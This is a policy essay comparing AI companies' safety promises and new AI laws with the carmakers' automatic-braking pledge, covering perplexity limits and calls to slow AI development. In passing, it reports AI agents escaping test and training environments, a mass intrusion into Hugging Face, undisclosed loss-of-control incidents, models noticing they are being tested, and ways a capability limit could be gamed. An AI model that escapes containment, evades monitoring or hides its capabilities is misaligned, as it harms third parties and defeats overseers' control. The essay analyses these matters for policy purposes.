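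The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that thinks a test is inappropriate, or has never allowed one before, could refuse and still claim to have kept its word.

Another passage commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in countries without such standards. Signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger incident reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a way to cooperate on reporting would help.

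The table sets out the main promises from all three agreements.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? | Deadline | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House: red-team new models | Partly, if the company publishes the results | None | The model must be more powerful than existing ones |
| White House: report on new models | Yes, by looking for the report | None | Same |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Yes | February 2025 | None |
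| Seoul: do not build or release a model whose risks are intolerable | Only with inside information | None | The company sets the threshold |
| Paris: be able to shut models down | Only with inside information | None | The model must be within the company's control |
| Paris: publish evaluation results in a standard format | Partly | None | Results must not be sensitive |
| Paris: support independent evaluation | Barely, because the company can call a test inappropriate | None | Several, including "where appropriate" |

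Only one of the seven promises has a deadline, and it is also one of the easiest to check. Twelve of the twenty companies met it or came close. But they only had to publish a document, whereas the carmakers had to change their products.

Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Paris Call was too weak, and noted that it contained no shared limits on risk. The Call is less than a month old, so there is no record yet of whether companies have kept it. The first useful sign would be whether the signatories create the public repository of evaluation results that they say they will.

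## Laws that turn AI promises into duties

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have made some of the promises from Washington and Seoul compulsory. The first two are in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many uses of AI. Since August 2, 2025, it has also imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the basic ones: documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the content used for training.

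The EU AI Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act states these duties in general terms, so the European Commission had independent experts write a more detailed code of practice, which it published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models write a safety framework, much like those companies promised in Seoul, and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

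Signing the code is optional. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a developer either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in some other way. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties as its rivals but loses the easiest way to show that it complies.

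For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. As of early December, the Commission appears not to have fined any model developer.

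The Commission may struggle to use these powers well. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for some high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It did not delay the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

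A further gap appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to a Chinese business news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. Even with them, its legal position might have been unclear, because the Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market and OpenAI described these models as experimental.

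### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws place their heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework. Smaller developers of equally large models must still publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

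| | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2 | In force since January 1 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Main documents | Training summary for the public; safety documents for the AI Office | Public safety framework and model reports | Public safety framework and model reports, plus registration with the state |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | The code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
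| Who decides which risks are acceptable | The developer, subject to the AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the law close to California's.

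The remaining American fines are small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Its maximum European fine would be $600 million. An American fine might still embarrass a company, but it is unlikely to persuade the company to delay an important model by several weeks.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York statute, under which a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have met this test. It might have counted in California, where the definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

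Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. This protects security details and makes it easier for companies to be frank, but customers and rivals will not learn which company had the incident. The carmakers' annual reports, by contrast, named every company that was behind on the braking pledge.

New York has begun preparing to enforce its law. It opened a registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

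At least one company has been publicly accused of breaching California's SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI, which had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. California does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53.

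### What the laws add to existing practice

Much of SB 53 requires what the leading developers were already doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the law required them, and all three normally published reports on new models, though sometimes late. NHTSA has likewise often required technology that carmakers had already adopted.

The law does add duties that apply whether or not a company has signed a voluntary commitment. A large developer must follow its published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it is doing so. It must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It also may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

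The laws will therefore probably have the most effect on companies that lagged behind. A developer that released its most powerful model without a safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now probably break California law.

The European rules go further than the state laws because they require developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks they find. Under the state laws, a company could adopt a framework that allows a high level of risk and still comply, as long as it described the framework honestly. The European rules also let a regulator demand evidence, examine the model itself and order changes.

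### Backsliding and weak standards

Supporters of these laws can point out that a legal promise is harder to abandon quietly than a voluntary one. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. A company also can't withdraw from a law the way X withdrew from the EU's voluntary disinformation code.

The state laws make companies follow their current promises but let them openly replace those promises with weaker ones. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, and the law did not require it to keep the promise. OpenAI can likewise keep the clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful.

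Laws that make AI companies' voluntary commitments binding may encourage weaker commitments. A precise commitment is easier to enforce, so a company's lawyers have a reason to replace it with a vague one. OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project shows how much can depend on a few words. If California's attorney general had sued and won, every developer would have had reason to remove similar sentences from its framework.

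The opposing worry is that a law will freeze a weak standard, because legislators who have acted once may feel they have dealt with the problem. That happened to some extent with automatic braking, when NHTSA cited the carmakers' pledge as a reason not to regulate. So far the states have moved faster on AI. Campaigners and legislators in New York were discussing a second version of the RAISE Act before the first had taken effect. The second version would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

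On balance, the case for writing the promises into law is stronger, mainly because a law also applies to companies that ignored the promises or never made them. The case would be stronger still if the law set a minimum that companies could not lower themselves. The European rules come closer to this, but their value will depend on how strictly the AI Office judges what developers submit.

### Federal attempts to override the states

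Congress can preempt state laws, or override them with federal law. In 2025 Republicans tried to block state regulation of AI for ten years without setting any federal standard, and the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court rules otherwise.

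Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected because the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

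On July 23 Obernolte and colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would set uniform national standards for model reports, risk management, independent audits and incident reporting, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audit requirement would go beyond both state laws.

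A Senate draft bill in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these proposals has become law. Bills that have not passed expire with the current Congress in early January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, which would need the president's signature.

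A single national standard would save companies from following many slightly different laws. The current frontier laws are similar enough that the benefit is modest, but it will grow as more states act. Illinois's law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The greater danger is a federal law that replaces the state laws and then goes unenforced, or takes as long to implement as the braking standard.

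### California's suit against OpenAI

Companies can also be sued under much older laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments properly. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

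Bonta relies on two legal theories, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes:

- **Unfair competition.** California law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, it acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.
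- **Public nuisance.** A court can order someone to stop interfering with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put the public, institutions and critical infrastructure at risk.

The unfair competition claim gives voluntary promises some legal weight. A court can penalise a company for misleading people about what it does, though it cannot force the company to keep a promise merely because it published one. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, but it may be harder to win because the state has to show a substantial and unreasonable threat to the public, and the known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

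California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from them and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each of two defendants for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Penalties would come to $265,000 if it counted only 53 undisclosed incidents, but $5 billion if it counted a million people whom OpenAI had misled.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fact that other companies have the same problem is relevant to whether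 OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

Liability can adapt to dangers legislators did not foresee, and does not require a regulator to approve each model. But it usually takes effect after something has gone wrong, and it is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for the damage. It may also discourage disclosure, because Bonta's strongest figures come from incidents OpenAI acknowledged.

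### Amodei's proposed legislation

Two weeks after California sued, Anthropic's chief executive called for much stricter laws than any American state has. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlines legislation with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
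2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
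5. An agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The second and fifth parts would change the American system most, because under them a public agency would decide whether a risk was acceptable. Parekh compares them to a licence to train. The proposal also covers models still in development, and the Hugging Face attack began with such a model.

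Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on both points but calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan without a law requiring it to. It already works with embedded evaluators and will try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for everyone. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals each day, so the difference is a fair illustration of why Amodei wants a law.

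Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates from the AI Futures Project's model that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic's rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress. These are medians from a speculative model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown.

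### The charge of regulatory capture

Since 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and a current adviser to him, has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the industry it is meant to control, often by protecting established companies from new competitors.

Safety rules can do this even if their supporters are sincere. If testing and audits cost $10 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $100 million. In October 2026 Sacks made a similar complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would classify models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and that Sacks expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

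His objection to the threshold is reasonable. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and because computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies each year. A revenue threshold or regular updates would largely solve this.

The broader charge fits the November plan less well. Anthropic is a leading developer, so a power to block training runs and a delay before using the best models would restrict it at least as much as a smaller rival. Anthropic might expect to pass the tests more easily than others, but a company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to defend stricter state laws and its own liability.

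Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Europe will soon have more of both. New EU rules that take effect on December 9 will make companies strictly liable for defective products, including software, so victims will not have to prove negligence. However, the rules compensate only individuals, so they would not have helped a company like Hugging Face.

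Dave Karpf shares some of Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but draws a different lesson. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people other than Amodei, but it is also a reason to have a law.

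## Whether the conditions for the braking pledge hold for frontier AI

Seven conditions helped the carmakers keep their pledge. None of them fully holds for frontier AI, though some come much closer than others.

| Condition | Automatic braking | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A proven, cheap safety measure | Yes | Some against misuse, none against losing control of a model |
| An agreed pass-or-fail test | Yes, though an easy one | No, but OpenAI has proposed a common measure |
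| An independent tester with money at stake | IIHS, which insurers fund | Independent testers, but none that pays for the damage |
| Public results by name | Yearly percentages | Partial, and hard to compare |
| Nearly all competitors inside | More than 99 percent of sales | Different companies have signed different promises |
| A credible rule in waiting | At first and at the end | Yes for testing and reporting, doubtful for slowing down |
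| Private gain from complying | Better ratings and sales | Yes for testing and reporting, rarely for delay |

### Safeguards with a short record

The carmakers promised to install technology that already worked. The letters that Beuse placed in NHTSA's docket cite more than a dozen studies of crashes and insurance claims involving Volvo, Honda, Subaru, Mazda and other makes.

In AI, safeguards against misuse, such as blocking dangerous requests, come closest to automatic braking. A developer can add them at a bearable cost, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

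Nobody has a proven way to keep control of a model much more capable than today's. One common check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of trouble. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting "further degradation" in the main ways of checking models. Pachocki also expects models to recognise more often when they are being tested. Automatic braking improved after 2016, but a promise to use today's AI safeguards could provide less protection each year.

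### Perplexity as a common limit

AI developers each set their own thresholds, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, so they have no equivalent of the braking test. OpenAI has now proposed a measure they could all share.

Pachocki (2026) made the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, followed with the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

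Their suggested yardstick, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number.

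Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Its log-perplexity is 0.80 and its perplexity is 2.2, so its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, for a log-perplexity of 0.56 and a perplexity of 1.7. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum score.

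*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o scored about 0.90. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, going from GPT-4o's score to that range means perplexity falls from about 2.5 to 2.

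The proposal is still far from a working standard. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A more basic difference is that perplexity measures how powerful a model is, while the braking test measured the safety equipment itself. Developers would therefore need a second test to decide whether their safeguards are good enough to go further. Pachocki suggests tying the first limit to a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, but the companies have not agreed on one.

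Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 1/4, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, it has predicted the word equally well, but its score is 0.69 because log-perplexity is averaged over tokens.

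This problem looks solvable. A tester could use the same text for every company and score the models per character. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called Pachocki's article valuable, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit.

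The measure misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers calculate it after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and gets feedback. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI created.

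| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily game the limit by changing its training to make the score worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler change to the training.

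Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements" and himself named progress outside pretraining as a problem. Kaplan would add a measure of a model's ability after all its training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants external auditors inside the companies. His measures are closer to the dangers but would be harder to turn into a pass-fail test.

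Larsen and colleagues also warn that progress could jump if a company breaks a limit or the industry relaxes it, because researchers will have kept finding better training methods that they were not allowed to use in full while the limit held. They still favour the proposal as a start, provided that a third party judges compliance.

The main alternative is to limit the computing power used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes this for a coalition led by the United States and China, with inspectors tracking AI chips. Chips are harder to disguise than test scores, but computing power is becoming a poor guide to a model's ability. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's and New York's laws use that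 threshold, so a limit set at the same level would not have stopped those models.

### Testers, insurers and published results

IIHS had a financial reason to want better brakes because its funders pay for crashes. Several independent bodies test AI, including METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office. They have expertise, and the AI Office also has legal powers, but none of them would have to pay if a model they had approved caused a disaster.

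Insurers are unlikely to fill that role soon. Car insurers can learn from millions of crashes which features reduce claims. Insurers have no similar record of AI catastrophes, the worst of which could cost more than any insurer could pay. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has little reason to pay for research on it. That could change if a law required developers to carry insurance. Nuclear operators already have a mutual insurer that charges badly run plants more.

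Governments have gone further than NHTSA could under the braking pledge. After Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026, the Trump administration took on "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration had intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models. But a developer can't prepare for case-by-case intervention the way it can for a published test.

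The latest news on publishing results is encouraging. OpenAI published its scores although Pachocki acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Anthropic followed within two weeks. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) urges Google and others to do the same. Each company used its own data and units, so for now the two curves show how fast each is progressing but not which one is ahead.

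### The calls to slow down

In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatures, while Constantin later reported 1,134. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

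In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

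The suit may well fail, because executives can praise the same idea in public without agreeing to anything. Even so, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting with their rivals.

The carmakers faced the same law. In the standard text of their letters, each company "independently and voluntarily commits" to fit AEB. The letters also record that NHTSA and IIHS "called upon automakers to convene a working group". Each company remains free to install better systems, to do so earlier and to choose its own technology. This wording presents the pledge as twenty separate decisions made at a regulator's request. An agreement between competitors can still be illegal when an official is present, but it is harder to allege that it was a secret plot against customers.

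AI developers could copy the form of the braking pledge, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that "labs could individually use". But an agreement to slow down would be harder to defend under antitrust law, which is centrally concerned with agreements to restrict supply. The carmakers promised customers an extra feature, whereas AI developers would be withholding a product that customers want. An antitrust waiver or a statute would therefore matter more for AI than it did for brakes.

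### Who is inside, and what waits outside

The US government took part in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia were at the meeting.

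Altman has said that discussing perplexity could further the accord's aim of setting safety standards. But in 2016 NHTSA wanted what the carmakers were promising, whereas this White House probably does not want a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Google and Meta have signed the accord but not the Paris Call, Microsoft and Mistral have signed only the Paris Call, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have signed neither. American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, where developers are closing the gap with models that anyone can download.

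The American companies also disagree about the goal. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a dispute over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Carmakers argued about dates and thresholds, but they all agreed that a car should brake to avoid a crash.

The threat of a binding rule varies by commitment. European and state laws already cover much of what companies promised about testing and reporting. No law yet requires them to slow down, though Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

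Some of the people calling for limits also help weaken that threat. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. He may sincerely want one national standard and dislike other kinds of regulation, but the fund's lobbying makes a costly rule less likely. Politicians have their own reasons to hesitate. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market depends on optimism about AI.

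Most carmakers kept improving after 2017, when the threat of a rule had faded, because ratings and customers rewarded them. An AI company that slows development gets no such reward, so a slowdown depends much more on the threat of a rule.

### Cheap promises and expensive ones

Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time and reassures customers, employees and regulators. Testing before release costs more, but it also helps a company find faults that would embarrass it later. Developers would probably do much of both without a pledge.

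Delaying a model's release costs a company far more than testing the model. Suppose a new model would add 10 percent to the sales of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Each day of delay would cost the company about $5.5 million in sales, so two days would cost more than a $10 million testing programme. A 60-day delay would cost about $330 million, even if no customer left for a rival.

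Strong security falls in between. A company wants to protect its models from thieves, but strict controls slow down its own researchers, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. That may be why companies scored so badly on this promise in the White House study.

Companies sometimes pause at their own expense. OpenAI stopped training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because it was worried about AI improving itself.

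These pauses count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. But each company chose when to stop and when to start again, and both of OpenAI's pauses followed an alarming incident. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop at a limit agreed in advance if nothing had yet gone wrong and a rival was about to overtake it.

### Predictions for the end of 2027

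The braking pledge suggests that AI companies will keep promises that cost little and are easy to check, but will stall on expensive ones unless a government steps in. The probabilities below are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish a safety report within 30 days of releasing each new flagship model | 85% | One flagship model has no report after 30 days |
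| At least one more leading developer publishes its perplexity scores | 60% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic have done so |
| Leading developers do not adopt a common numerical limit with an outside judge unless a law requires it | 85% | Three of them adopt one voluntarily |
| No leading developer chooses to stop training its most capable models for more than three months | 85% | One does so without a government order |
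| No leading developer publishes an outsider's finding that its model weights are safe from a well-funded foreign government | 80% | One publishes such a finding |

Because California law now requires such reports, the first prediction is a poor test of whether voluntary promises work, and the second is a better one.

A law that applied the same limit to every American developer would do most to change the third and fourth. Antitrust guidance would help a little by letting companies negotiate openly. A serious accident could make a long pause more likely, since smaller incidents have already led to short ones. A cheap and reliable way to monitor models would also help, because companies could then meet the conditions for passing a limit without a long wait.

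### Is AI too different to compare?

The best argument against the comparison is that partial compliance protects the public much less in AI. If 95 percent of new cars have automatic brakes, the public gets roughly 95 percent of the benefit. An attacker who wants to build a biological weapon, however, needs only one capable model that will help, even if 95 percent of equally capable models refuse. A single careless developer could also harm everyone by losing control of a powerful model, however careful its rivals are.

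Car safety researchers can also learn from mistakes by counting crashes and improving the brakes, but nobody could learn from an AI catastrophe that people do not survive. The pledge spread a known remedy through an industry, while AI developers are promising to hold back from dangers they can't yet measure well. On this view, the carmakers' success is weak evidence of whether AI companies will restrain themselves.

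This argument is convincing for pauses and limits on what AI systems can do, but weaker for reporting, outside testing and ordinary safeguards against misuse, which resemble what carmakers did. It also implies that AI needs more than a pledge, because the few companies that refuse to join may matter most.

The speed of AI progress is the best argument for acting voluntarily anyway. Cotra and Denain found that since early 2026 the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. The carmakers negotiated their pledge in about five months. At the current rate, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall by 0.065 in that time, more than twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An American car safety rule can take eight years from Congress's order to the compliance date, and an AI rule that took that long would apply to models nobody uses any more.

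Legislators can move faster than NHTSA. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, though it mostly required what the leading companies already did. Voluntary standards can go out of date too. The braking pledge still used a 2013 test in 2026, and an AI limit could become useless within months of adoption. Any promise AI companies make now would need a fixed revision schedule, which the carmakers' pledge never had, and someone other than the companies to decide when to loosen a limit.
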